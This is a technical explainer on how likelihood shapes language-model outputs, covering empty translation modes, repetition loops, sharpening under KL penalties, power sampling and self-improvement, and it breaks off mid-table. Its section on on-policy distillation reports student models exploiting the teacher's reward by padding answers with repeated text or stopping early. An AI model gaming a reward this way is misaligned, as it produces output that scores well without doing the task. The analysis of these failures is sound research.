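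The most probable text may also be bad because different wordings of the same reply split its probability. "I don't know" has fewer variants than most specific replies, so its probability is split less. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this makes outputs generic when a model is uncertain, but they did not test it.

### Repetition makes more repetition likely

Language models learn that text that has already repeated itself will probably keep repeating. Suppose each token has a probability of 0.3 in a new ten-token sentence and 0.95 in a repeated one. Ten new sentences have a total log-likelihood of about −120, while one new sentence followed by nine copies has about −17. The repetitive text is therefore about 10⁴⁵ times as likely.

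These numbers are invented, but experiments show the same effect. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), the probability of a sentence rose significantly after ten repetitions in every model tested, including models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. A single repeated token was enough to start the effect. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports that repetition raises a sentence's probability more when that probability is high to begin with. Greedy search picks such sentences, so it is especially prone to loops.

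This explains why loops continue better than it explains why they start. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) describes repetition as a fallback that models, especially small ones, use when they are uncertain what comes next. Pipis and colleagues offer a more precise account for reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. In a hard problem, the next useful step depends on the details, but the model can always restate a known fact, just as it can answer almost any question with "I don't know".

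They tested this with a small model that had to find a path through a simple network with five routes out of a junction. In the training examples, the traveller took a step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and went back to the start with probability 0.3. The model couldn't learn which route was right, so by the formula each should get 0.7/5, or 0.14, less than the 0.3 for going back. Under greedy search the model kept returning to the start and solved only 5.5% of the problems, while guessing a route would solve 20%.

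Pipis and colleagues then trained a similar model on data in which one example in a thousand contained an endless loop. This hardly changed the model's behaviour at first, but once it had started looping, the probability that it would go back again rose towards 1. As with empty translations, a tiny amount of bad data had a large effect on the most probable output.

### Are the models, the data or the mode to blame?

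Stahlberg and Byrne treat empty modes as a serious failure of the models. Eikema and Aziz reply that the models are mostly fine and the mistake is choosing the mode. In their experiments, random samples matched the lengths and word patterns of human translations reasonably well, while beam search outputs deviated from them. The models also seem to give empty translations little probability. Depending on the languages and the kind of text, 3% to 33% of source sentences produced an empty translation at least once in 1,000 samples, and those usually produced only one.

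That defence is slightly overstated, because the samples were worse than beam search on average, sometimes by a wide margin. Bad data can ruin the mode of a perfect model, as Yoshida and colleagues point out, but it can't be the whole explanation either. Shi and colleagues got empty translations for about half of their German and English test sentences, even though the training data contained no empty examples.

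The three positions are compatible. A small error in the model and a small amount of bad data both put a little probability on one bad output, and choosing the mode returns that output whenever it is more probable than every good one. Ordinary training does little to prevent this. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that the training loss depends only on the probability of the text that actually occurred. Putting a probability of 1 in 10,000 on an empty output adds only about 0.0001 to the loss for each example, but it can be enough to make that output the mode.

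Changing the training can nearly eliminate empty modes. *Digging Errors in NMT* (Yan, Meng and colleagues, 2021) found them for 64.7% of sentences with a standard English-to-German model, 34.9% without label smoothing and 0.93% after adding machine-made translations to the training data. But a model whose mode isn't empty can still rank its outputs badly. In the same study, standard models ranked the most probable translations of each sentence barely better than chance. They ranked random samples much better, so likelihood could still separate good translations from bad ones across a broad range.

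Better models should reduce the causes that come from poor learning but can't remove the others, since even a perfect model has an atypical mode and must divide its probability among all the ways of saying something. None of these exact searches covered a model with more than seven billion parameters, so they can't show how often the largest current models have empty modes.

Loops became less common as models grew and their training data improved, but they returned with reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues tested several open reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest, and counted an answer as looping if it contained the same run of 30 tokens at least 20 times. With greedy search, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its answers, and a related 32-billion-parameter model looped in 37%. Most models looped more often on harder problems. Speech models have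 the same weakness. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), researchers inserted the word "purple" into conversations with two models that can listen and talk at the same time. The more often they inserted it, the more often the models said it over the next 20 seconds.

Developers usually deal with loops by avoiding the mode. They recommend temperatures of about 0.6 to 1 for reasoning models, as *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes. Sampling at these temperatures stops most loops but doesn't correct the probabilities that cause them. In a version of the network task whose training examples included some wrong turns, the model at temperature 1 took an average of 67 steps, while a perfect learner would have needed 25.

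## What does optimising for likelihood do to a model's outputs?

Training a model to maximise likelihood moves probability towards responses that were already likely. This is called sharpening, and how far it goes depends on what else the training objective contains.

### The optimum is a sharpened copy of the model

Suppose the reward for a response is log p(y | x), its log-likelihood under some scoring model p. With no penalty added, the average reward is highest when the trained model always writes the most likely response under p. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that the model would also collapse to a single response under a reward that captured human preferences perfectly, if one response scored highest.

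An entropy bonus keeps the outputs varied. Zenn and Geiping prove that if training maximises average log p plus 1/α times the entropy, the best model is the power distribution, which is p^α rescaled to sum to one. An entropy weight of 1 gives p itself, and a smaller weight gives a sharper distribution.

The usual KL penalty has a similar effect. With π for the trained model and π_ref for the reference model, training maximises the average over π's responses of

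log p − β (log π − log π_ref) = −β [log π − log(π_ref × p^(1/β))].

Let π* be π_ref × p^(1/β), divided by a constant Z so that it sums to one. The objective then equals −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z, which is highest when the KL divergence is zero, so the best model is π*. If the scoring model is also the reference model, π* is proportional to p^(1 + 1/β). The exponent is always above 1, so the penalty limits the sharpening but doesn't prevent it.

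Suppose a model has four possible responses, A to D:

| Training | Exponent | A | B | C | D | Effective number of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3.6 |
| β = 1 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 2.9 |
| β = 0.5 | 3 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 2.4 |
| β = 0.1 | 11 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.0005 | 0.0000002 | 1.2 |

The last column is the exponential of the entropy, which would be 4 if all four responses were equally likely. If D is the best response, training with β = 0.5 makes the model ten times less likely to produce it.

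Some developers use the per-token log-likelihood as the reward instead. Among responses of T tokens, the exponent is 1 + 1/(βT). With β = 0.001, it is 3 for 500-token responses and 21 for 50-token responses, so the same β sharpens the distribution over short responses much more.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study this reward as a way for a model to improve without outside feedback. They note that scoring a response is easy, but finding the most likely one is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method is fast on every instance. Training can do some of that search in advance. Besides reinforcement learning, they analyse a simpler method that samples N responses to each prompt, keeps the most likely one and trains the model to imitate it. In the example above, with N = 3, D is kept only if all three samples are D, which happens once in a thousand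 prompts.

### Does the direction of the KL penalty matter?

KL divergence has two directions, and people often blame the usual one for narrowing a model's outputs. Suppose a target model, asked to name a large American city, answers "New York" or "Los Angeles" with probability 0.49 each, and "New Angeles" or "Los York" with probability 0.01 each. A simpler model has to imitate it, but chooses the second word independently of the first.

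Forward KL, KL(target ‖ model), averages the log-probability gap between the target and the model over the target's outputs, so it is large when the model gives very low probability to something the target often produces. The simpler model minimises it by choosing each word half the time. It covers both cities, but half of its answers are nonsense. This behaviour is called mode-covering.

Reverse KL, KL(model ‖ target), averages the log-probability gap between the model and the target over the model's own outputs, so it penalises the model more for giving nonsense answers than for leaving out good ones. The simpler model now does best by answering "New York" about 95% of the time and "Los Angeles" almost never (or the other way round), and only about 5% of its answers are nonsense. Concentrating on one good answer in this way is called mode-seeking.

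*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) argues that the reverse KL penalty used in ordinary reinforcement learning is mostly not what makes outputs narrow, so switching to forward KL is not a simple remedy. A model that could base its later words on its first could match the target distribution exactly, and both directions of KL would then lead to the same answer. Large language models are flexible enough that the shape of the target usually matters more than the direction.

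With a forward penalty, the optimum for the four responses is β × π_ref / (Λ − r), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. At β = 0.5, A to D have shares of 0.625, 0.247, 0.099 and 0.029, close to the reverse penalty's 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01. The difference is larger at β = 0.1, where D has 0.7% under the forward penalty and almost nothing under the reverse one. But A still has 88% under the forward penalty, so switching direction protects rare responses without preventing the most likely one from dominating.

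For the usual reverse penalty, the relative probability of two responses at the optimum is

log [π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + (r₁ − r₂)/β.

With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one response about 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally likely under the reference model. The other response's probability is then effectively zero, so the output can collapse despite the penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every response with some probability under the reference model keeps some. Its proof is correct, but it allows probabilities as small as 10⁻⁴³.

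The formula also shows why likelihood is an unusually bad reward for variety. When the reward is independent of likelihood, a better response can overtake a likelier one. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, a response with a reward of 1.0 starts out about 6.7 times less likely than one with a reward of 0.75, and overtakes it once β falls below 0.13. If the reward is the reference model's own log-likelihood, the likelier response also has the higher reward, so lowering β only widens the gap between the two.

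The paper's title is too strong for tasks in which all correct answers earn the same reward. The second term is then zero, so the optimum keeps the correct answers in their original proportions, and rare ones become no rarer relative to the others.

In practice, though, it often disappears. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to choose randomly between 1 and 2, with a reward of 1 for either number. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers. In most, that number was 1, which the original model already favoured. The formula can't explain the runs that ended with 2, so the way training reaches the optimum, or fails to, must also matter.

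*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one reason why training may still narrow a model's outputs. If the model can't represent the ideal distribution, a small β makes correctness matter far more than closeness to the original model. Training then tends towards a narrow set of valid answers, just as the simpler city model settled on "New York". This prediction is qualitative, and it doesn't show how often these conditions hold for large language models.

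### Whatever goes with likelihood increases too

Sharpening also changes every feature of the outputs that is correlated with likelihood. Let f(y) be any measurable feature of a response, such as its length, or 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Zenn and Geiping give the exact rate at which its average changes as the exponent α rises:

d/dα (average of f) = Cov(f, log p).

Both the average and the covariance are over the outputs of the power distribution at that α. The result follows because raising α changes the log-probability of each response at a rate equal to its log p minus the current average of log p. Responses that are likelier than average therefore gain probability, which raises the average of any feature that correlates positively with log p.

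- **Length.** Longer responses usually have a lower total log-likelihood, so sharpening shortens the outputs. A per-token reward follows the same identity with that reward in place of log p, and can have the opposite effect, because a long loop of predictable tokens raises the average.
- **Stock phrases.** Familiar wording becomes more common even where it makes the response no better.
- **Correctness.** Accuracy rises if correct responses tend to be the likelier ones, and falls if they don't.

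In the four-response example, suppose A and D are correct. Sharpening with an exponent of 3 then raises the model's accuracy from 50% to 65%. If B and C are correct instead, accuracy falls from 50% to 35%. The training is the same in both cases because it uses no information about which responses are correct.

The covariance can also change sign as the exponent increases. If only B is correct, accuracy rises from 30% to 30.5% at an exponent of 1.5, returns to 30% at 2, and falls to 4% at 11. A little sharpening takes probability from C and D, which are worse than B, but more sharpening takes it from B as well. So an early improvement in quality doesn't guarantee that further training on the same reward will help.

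### Low temperature is a different kind of sharpening

Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but it sharpens each next-token distribution separately. A temperature of 0.5 squares and rescales the token probabilities at each step, whereas the power distribution with α = 2 squares the probabilities of whole responses and rescales them once.

The invented film critic from the first section starts with "Good" half the time, and with "Dull" and "Slow" a quarter of the time each. At temperature 0.5, "Dull" and "Slow" remain equally common, at 17% each. Under the power distribution, "Dull" gets 19%, while all the responses that start with "Slow" get only 6% in total. This is because "Dull" ends the response, while "Slow" can continue in five ways, and squaring shrinks five small probabilities by a larger factor than a single probability equal to their sum.

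Zenn and Geiping prove that low-temperature sampling and sampling from the power distribution agree only if the rescaling factors cancel out across every possible response, which they generally don't. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) shows that the resulting distributions can be almost completely different even for two-token responses. Suppose a model starts with X 60% of the time, followed by one of ten equally likely tokens. The other 40% of the time it starts with Y, which is always followed by the same token. At a temperature of 0.25, the model starts with X 84% of the time. Under the corresponding power distribution (α = 4), it starts with Y more than 99% of the time.

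Zhou and colleagues see this as a form of planning, because the power distribution favours first steps that lead to a few very likely continuations over those that lead to many less likely ones. That may help in mathematics, where an early choice of method can decide whether a proof works. But a first step can also have many continuations because there are many good ways to finish the sentence, and the power distribution penalises such steps too.

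### When another model's likelihood is the reward

The clearest tests of likelihood as a reward use a separate scoring model with fixed weights, so training can't change the scorer. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes responses and a teacher model, usually a stronger one, scores every token. The score is the token's log-probability under the teacher minus its log-probability under the student. The teacher term is a likelihood reward, and subtracting the student term acts as an entropy bonus with a weight of 1. By the earlier result, the student that maximises this score is an exact copy of the teacher, with no sharpening.

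*MiniLLM* (2023) reports that the reward favoured short text so strongly that student models produced empty responses. They also produced repeated phrases that the teacher scored highly. The remedies included adjusting the reward for length and having the teacher help choose tokens during training.

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examines a more extreme failure. It used Qwen3-4B as the teacher and the untuned version of Qwen3-1.7B as the student, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. It tested both models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest.

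| Model | Correct | Average length in tokens | Cut off at the limit | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The student got more problems right, but nearly all its responses ran on until they reached the length limit. The training curves looked normal throughout, so nobody watching only the loss would have noticed the problem.

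The teacher rewarded repetitive text even though it rarely generates such text itself. It scores each token given what the student has already written, so once a loop has started, tokens that continue it get high scores. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) tested this by giving a Qwen3-8B teacher the beginnings of repetitive student responses and having it generate the rest. The teacher continued the student's pattern in 93% of cases.

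The usual way of calculating the updates makes this worse. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* that the standard method credits each token only with its own score and ignores its effect on later tokens. This makes training more stable, but a token that starts a loop isn't penalised for the repetition that follows. They also found that most tokens get negative scores. A token in a loop scores close to zero because both models give it a high probability, so it scores higher than most ordinary text.

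Padding can therefore improve a response's average score. If 500 tokens average −0.2, adding 7,500 tokens of repeated text that score zero raises the average to about −0.01. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this exploit and its opposite, in which the student writes a safe opening such as "We are given the problem" and stops before the harder tokens. Which exploit appears depends on the pairing of student and teacher models.

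The same kind of reward can also work well. Cui and colleagues used it with a teacher called JustRL-1.5B to raise a different student's accuracy on the same contests from 20.9% to 37.1%, without severe repetition. The teacher and student had started as the same model, so the student's writing was probably more like the teacher's own. But the two experiments also used different students and training problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. A larger teacher wasn't enough to prevent the failure, since Qwen3 teachers with 8 and 30 billion parameters produced a similar pattern.

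Cui and colleagues could have predicted both outcomes before training. When they ranked the untrained students' responses by the teacher's score, the responses JustRL scored highest were shorter and more often correct, while those Qwen3-4B scored highest were long and repetitive. Developers could run the same check with little compute before using any likelihood reward.

To test whether rewarding the loops caused the collapse, they kept the Qwen3-4B teacher but excluded from training every response that reached the length limit. The student recovered, and its average accuracy on four sets of contest problems rose from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though only about a tenth of the responses remained. With the 8-billion-parameter teacher, the same change added only half a percentage point.

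A fixed model's likelihood can also supply preference labels. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a student model writes several responses to each prompt, a teacher model scores them by per-token log-likelihood, and the student is trained to rank them as the teacher did. Gu, Li and colleagues recognised that such labels would favour "pros and cons" over "cons and pros", though the two mean the same thing. So they mixed in a verdict-token score, the probability that the teacher gave to each response's letter in a multiple-choice question.

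With the mixed labels, a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 student's win rate rose from 37.6% to 60.0% on Arena-Hard, a test scored by a model judge, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 51.6% to 59.3%. Direct preference optimisation, a standard way to train on preference pairs, reached 57.4% and 57.1%, so the mixed labels did better by only two or three points. Some of that advantage may come from the multiple-choice score rather than from likelihood.

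## Are more likely answers more often correct?

Across different questions, answers to which a model assigns higher likelihood are usually correct more often. Likelihood is a much weaker guide to which of two answers to the same question is correct. Sharpening depends on this second comparison, because it only moves probability between responses to the same prompt.

### Four ways to compare likelihood with correctness

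Zenn and Geiping measured how likelihood relates to correctness in Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They tested both base models and post-trained models, which developers have trained further as assistants. The models answered six benchmarks using eight decoding methods, which are procedures for choosing text from a model's probabilities. Four of the methods, including low-temperature sampling, change each next-token distribution. Beam search and best-of-N, which samples N responses and keeps the most likely one, try to find the most probable response. The other two approximate the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole response to a power α above 1.

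| Comparison | What Zenn and Geiping found |
|---|---|
| Across the prompts in a benchmark, with one model and method | Likelier responses are usually correct more often |
| Among responses to one prompt | Correlations centre on zero, except on MATH500, where the average is positive |
| Across settings of one method | Settings that raise likelihood lower accuracy about as often as they raise it |
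| Across methods | Methods that find likelier responses are not reliably more accurate |

Across prompts, the link between likelihood and correctness was strongest on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, where it was nearly perfect for the base version of Qwen3-8B. It was weaker but still positive on tests of science, medicine, programming and general knowledge.

IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions, was the exception. Base models' more likely responses were correct less often on this benchmark, while post-trained models showed a small positive link between likelihood and correctness. Zenn and Geiping suggest that base models may have seen few examples of following instructions. Length could also contribute, because total log-likelihood favours short responses and some IFEval prompts set a minimum length.

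The nearly perfect correlation overstates how well likelihood predicts whether a single response is correct. Zenn and Geiping sorted responses into ten bins by likelihood and correlated the bins' averages, which hides the variation among single responses. If accuracy rose evenly from 45% in the least likely bin to 55% in the most likely, the correlation would be 1 between bins but only about 0.06 over single responses.

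The comparison within each prompt used 32 responses, sampled at a temperature of 0.25 and ranked by likelihood. Correct responses were more likely than incorrect ones on some prompts and less likely on about as many others. Sampling at a low temperature leaves out most unlikely text, so a wider range of responses might show a stronger link between likelihood and correctness. But a practical system would have to choose from low-temperature responses like these.

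Likelihood has the same weakness in voting. Self-consistency, a common way to combine several responses, takes a majority vote over their final answers. Weighting each vote by the response's probability often made the result worse than counting all votes equally.

Zenn and Geiping also did not find a decoding method that reliably exploits likelihood. Even when they used the correct answers to choose each method's best setting, none consistently beat low-temperature sampling across the benchmarks.

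### How easy questions create a correlation

Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard one 100 times each. It assigns a higher likelihood to all its answers to the easy question, whether they are right or wrong.

| Question | Correct responses | Log-likelihood if correct | Log-likelihood if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 of 100 | −21 | −19 |
| Hard | 20 of 100 | −61 | −59 |

Within each question, the wrong answers are more likely than the correct ones. Averaging over all 200 responses reverses this pattern, with a mean log-likelihood of −28.3 for correct responses and −54.6 for wrong ones, which makes likelihood look like a better guide to correctness than it is.

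Choosing the likelier of two responses therefore gives a correct answer only when both are correct, which happens 81% of the time on the easy question and 4% of the time on the hard one. A random choice would be correct 90% of the time on the easy question and 20% of the time on the hard one.

A correlation across prompts can still help someone who has time to check only some of a model's answers. They could start with the least likely ones, which in this example mostly come from the hard question. But best-of-N and likelihood rewards compare responses to the same prompt, so we can't tell from a correlation across prompts whether either method will work.

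Likelihood also tends to be a better guide to correctness where a model is already more accurate. In Zenn and Geiping's results, the link across prompts was stronger where accuracy was higher, with a correlation of 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. The link within a prompt also tended to be stronger when more of its responses were correct.

### The best evidence for likelihood

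Karan and Du (2025) make the strongest case in *Reasoning with Sampling: Your Base Model is Smarter Than You Think*. They sampled from a base model's power distribution, without training it further, and nearly matched the accuracy of the same model after reinforcement learning.

Sampling from this distribution exactly would mean adding up the powered probabilities of all possible responses. Karan and Du avoid that with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only has to compare two responses at a time. With α = 4, it works like this:

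1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 0.25.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The algorithm compares the two versions and decides whether to keep the new one.
4. After ten attempts at rewriting, the model adds another block and the process repeats. Later rewrites can start in earlier blocks, so an early mistake isn't final.
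5. The response is complete when the model ends it or it reaches 3,072 tokens.

The probability of keeping the new version in step 3 is

min(1, [p(new) / p(old)]⁴ × q(old) / q(new)),

where p is the model's likelihood and q is the probability that the rewriting step would produce that version. The second ratio corrects for text that the rewriting step proposes unusually often. If a new version has a log-likelihood 1 higher than the old one, the first factor is e⁴, or about 55. If the rewriting step is also 150 times as likely to produce it, the product is 0.36, and the algorithm keeps it 36% of the time.

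Karan and Du compared this with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that scores several responses to each prompt relative to one another. Their GRPO training rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems similar to those in MATH500. They tested both methods on MATH500, HumanEval (164 programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (198 difficult multiple-choice science questions). All figures are percentages correct.

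| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
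| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

These are large gains from likelihood alone, and power sampling beat low-temperature sampling in all nine rows. But on MATH500, low temperature by itself provided more than 60% of the improvement for every model, with almost no extra computation. Power sampling generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

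The comparison with reinforcement learning is also uneven. The biggest win over GRPO was on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, where training on mathematics had lowered the score from 21.3% to 13.4%. On MATH500, the test closest to the training problems, GRPO scored higher for both Qwen models.

Karan and Du also measured the per-token log-likelihood that the original Qwen model assigned to answers from its GRPO-trained version. These answers were concentrated at the very top of the range, even though the training had rewarded correctness and not likelihood. This is more direct evidence that, in mathematics, higher likelihood and correctness largely go together for this model.

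### Planning or just few wordings?

*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) uses an imaginary model adding 2 and 2 to illustrate why whole-response likelihood might help with reasoning. In 60% of its responses, the model starts by guessing, and 55% of those guesses are correct. In the other 40%, it plans, and 95% of those responses are correct.

The model gives the correct planned answer a probability of 0.38, the correct guess 0.33, and the incorrect guess 0.27, so it is right 71% of the time. At a temperature of 0.25, it guesses more often and is right 74% of the time. Under the power distribution with α = 4, the correct planned answer is the most common response, and accuracy rises to 86%.

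This result depends on the plan having only one possible wording. If the model could word each planned answer in ten equally likely ways, each wording of the correct one would have a probability of only 0.038. After raising probabilities to the fourth power, the model would almost never plan, and accuracy would fall to 69%, below where it started.

Ji and colleagues also made power sampling up to about ten times faster. Their method considers several possible next blocks, has the model write trial continuations of each, and favours the blocks with likely continuations. On MATH500 it was slightly more accurate than Karan and Du's sampler for every model they tested, including one with 32 billion parameters.

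They also compared their sampler with majority voting over 16 responses. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, voting got 78.9% right, compared with 75.8% for their sampler and 78.5% for GRPO. With the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, their sampler did better than voting, at 70.8% against 67.0%. Still, the Qwen2.5-Math-7B result shows that a model's responses can contain useful information that likelihood doesn't capture.

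Power sampling improved accuracy much less for a model already trained with reinforcement learning. It raised the MATH500 score of DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL from 49.2% to 50.2%, while low-temperature sampling lowered it to 41.2%.

### Can a model train itself on its own likelihood?

Power sampling spends extra computation on every question, whereas the self-improvement that Huang and colleagues study spends it once, during training.

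Huang and colleagues propose that a model may be able to improve itself even though it can't get new information from its own outputs. They suggest it may already have the information but be unable to use it easily, because scoring a good response is much easier than finding one.

The simpler method, which trains a model to imitate the most likely of N samples, works only if the samples include the response it is meant to find. In the theory, this condition is called coverage. If the model writes a response once in 100 attempts on average, 50 samples will include it about 39% of the time, and 300 samples about 95% of the time. A response that appears once in a million attempts will almost never be among them.

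Long responses make coverage much harder. Even if every token has a probability of 0.95, a particular 200-token response has a probability of only about 1 in 28,500. Huang and colleagues prove that, with enough coverage and a fixed number of samples per prompt, the imitation method is close to the best possible in the worst case. Methods that adjust the number of samples to the prompt can do better. Reinforcement learning can avoid the coverage requirement if it deliberately explores responses that the original model rarely writes.

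All of these guarantees are about finding the most likely response. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming this response is also useful. A model can assign a high likelihood to the correct answer and an even higher one to a wrong answer. Better search or more exploration then only makes the wrong answer easier to find.

Their experiments with seven models on six tasks suggest that the assumption often holds for reasoning problems. Keeping the likeliest of 50 samples was often more accurate than greedy search, and training on such responses also helped in the cases they tested.

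They also report that Phi-3.5-mini's correct answers to mathematics problems had noticeably higher likelihoods than its incorrect ones. That comparison pools answers to different problems, so the difference could arise because answers to easy problems are both more likely and more often correct. The best-of-50 results are better evidence because they compare answers to the same problem.

### The samplers miss their target

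Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that existing samplers don't come close to the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation, and that getting closer doesn't reliably improve results. This is evidence against the power distribution itself explaining the gains from power sampling, because if it did, a more accurate sampler should do better.

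Karan and Du's algorithm compares long passages whose log-likelihoods can differ by tens of units. Multiplying these differences by four makes nearly every decision to accept or reject a passage certain. As α rises, the algorithm increasingly behaves like a simple search that accepts more likely text and rejects the rest. Ji and colleagues' estimate has a similar weakness, because the most likely trial continuation dominates the average.

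A third sampler, Power-SMC, writes many versions of a response in parallel, gives each a weight, and periodically replaces low-weight versions with copies of high-weight ones. Talwar and colleagues started it with 64 versions. Within 64 tokens, a handful had nearly all the weight, and the final versions all descended from six distinct beginnings. Raising α from 1.5 to 4 hardly changed the likelihood of the results, though a higher α should have made them more likely.

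They then tried to reproduce Power-SMC's gains without targeting the power distribution. One method was ordinary best-of-N, scored by either total or per-token log-likelihood. Another generated 16 answers in parallel and, after every 64 tokens, kept the four most likely and copied them. The table shows the percentage of MATH500 problems each method solved.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, base | Qwen2.5-7B, post-trained | Phi-3.5-mini |
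|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Best-of-N, total | 62.6 | 75.9 | 43.8 |
| Best-of-N, per token | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Best-of-N with repeated selection | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Training towards the power distribution | Collapsed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

Best-of-N with repeated selection recovered all of Power-SMC's advantage over low temperature for the post-trained Qwen model, 92% for the base model and just under 80% for Phi. Plain best-of-N did less well, and recovered none of the advantage for the base model when it selected by total log-likelihood. Ji and colleagues also found plain best-of-N weaker than power sampling. So the search method affects the results, even if it doesn't need to target the power distribution.

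On GPQA, Power-SMC beat low temperature by less than one percentage point for the two Qwen models and did worse for Phi. Repeated selection did worse than low temperature for all three models. Talwar and colleagues measured accuracy only for Power-SMC, so they base their case against the other two samplers on how those samplers behave, not on a comparison of scores.

To approximate the power distribution more closely, they trained each model with a reward whose exact optimum is that distribution. The post-trained Qwen model scored highest in the study, with 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA. The base version collapsed into very short responses, because shorter text has a higher total likelihood. The samplers avoided this only because they did not match the power distribution accurately, just as beam search in translation benefits from failing to find the most likely output.

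This training doesn't establish how good the exact power distribution would be. Its loss equals the distance from the target minus an unknown constant, so a falling loss shows that the model is getting closer to the target but not how far away it still is. The theory does, however, predict the collapse for a model without a strong tendency to write full answers.

### More correct responses can lose a vote

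Sharpening can make a single response more accurate while making a vote over many responses less accurate. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer through two lines of reasoning, each with probability 0.20. It reaches one wrong answer through one line of reasoning with probability 0.30, and thirty other wrong answers with probability 0.01 each. The correct answer wins a vote over many responses by 40% to 30%.

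With α = 2, the correct answer's share rises to 46% because the thirty rare answers almost vanish, so a single response is more likely to be correct than before. But the main wrong answer's share rises to 52%, so the vote now picks it instead of the correct answer.

*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) found the same pattern in real models. In one representative setting, sharpening raised the average share of correct responses from 0.433 to 0.464, but the correct answer's average lead over the strongest wrong answer fell from 0.132 to −0.072.

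Yang and colleagues tested three models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on programming, competition mathematics and university physics. Each model wrote eight ordinary responses to every problem. They then compared an equal vote among the responses with a vote weighted to imitate the power distribution at α = 4. The weighted vote did worse in seven of the nine combinations of model and test. In the worst case, Nemotron-4B's score on competition mathematics fell from 34.1% to 15.7%.

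A response whose log-likelihood is 2 higher than another's gets about 400 times the weight, so the method often amounts to choosing the most likely of the eight responses. It scored higher than taking the first response in seven of nine cases. Both failures were with Nemotron-4B, the weakest model, which fits Zenn and Geiping's finding that likelihood is less informative where accuracy is low.

In these tests, Yang and colleagues weighted votes among ordinary responses instead of drawing new samples from the power distribution. In a separate check, weighted votes and repeated runs of Power-SMC gave the same answer to 99.55% of 1,118 questions. But the weighted votes in that check used Power-SMC outputs, not ordinary responses, so the check doesn't fully support the shortcut in the main experiment.

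### When does sharpening help?

For correctness on a single prompt, the covariance formula for sharpening has a simpler form. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, prove that

dP/dα = P(1 − P)δ,

where P is the probability of a correct response at the current α. The gap δ is the average log-likelihood of correct responses minus that of wrong ones, at the same α. More sharpening helps if the gap is positive and hurts if it is negative.

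Because of the factor P(1 − P), sharpening raises accuracy quickly only if the model is already reasonably good. With a gap of 1, accuracy initially rises at a rate of 25 percentage points per unit of α if the model is right half the time, but only about 2 points if it is right 2% of the time. If the model never gives a correct response, sharpening can't produce one.

The gap can change sign as α grows. Strong sharpening leaves only the most likely responses, so the result eventually depends on whether the single most likely response is correct.

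| Likelier on average at α = 1 | Single likeliest response | Effect of raising α |
|---|---|---|
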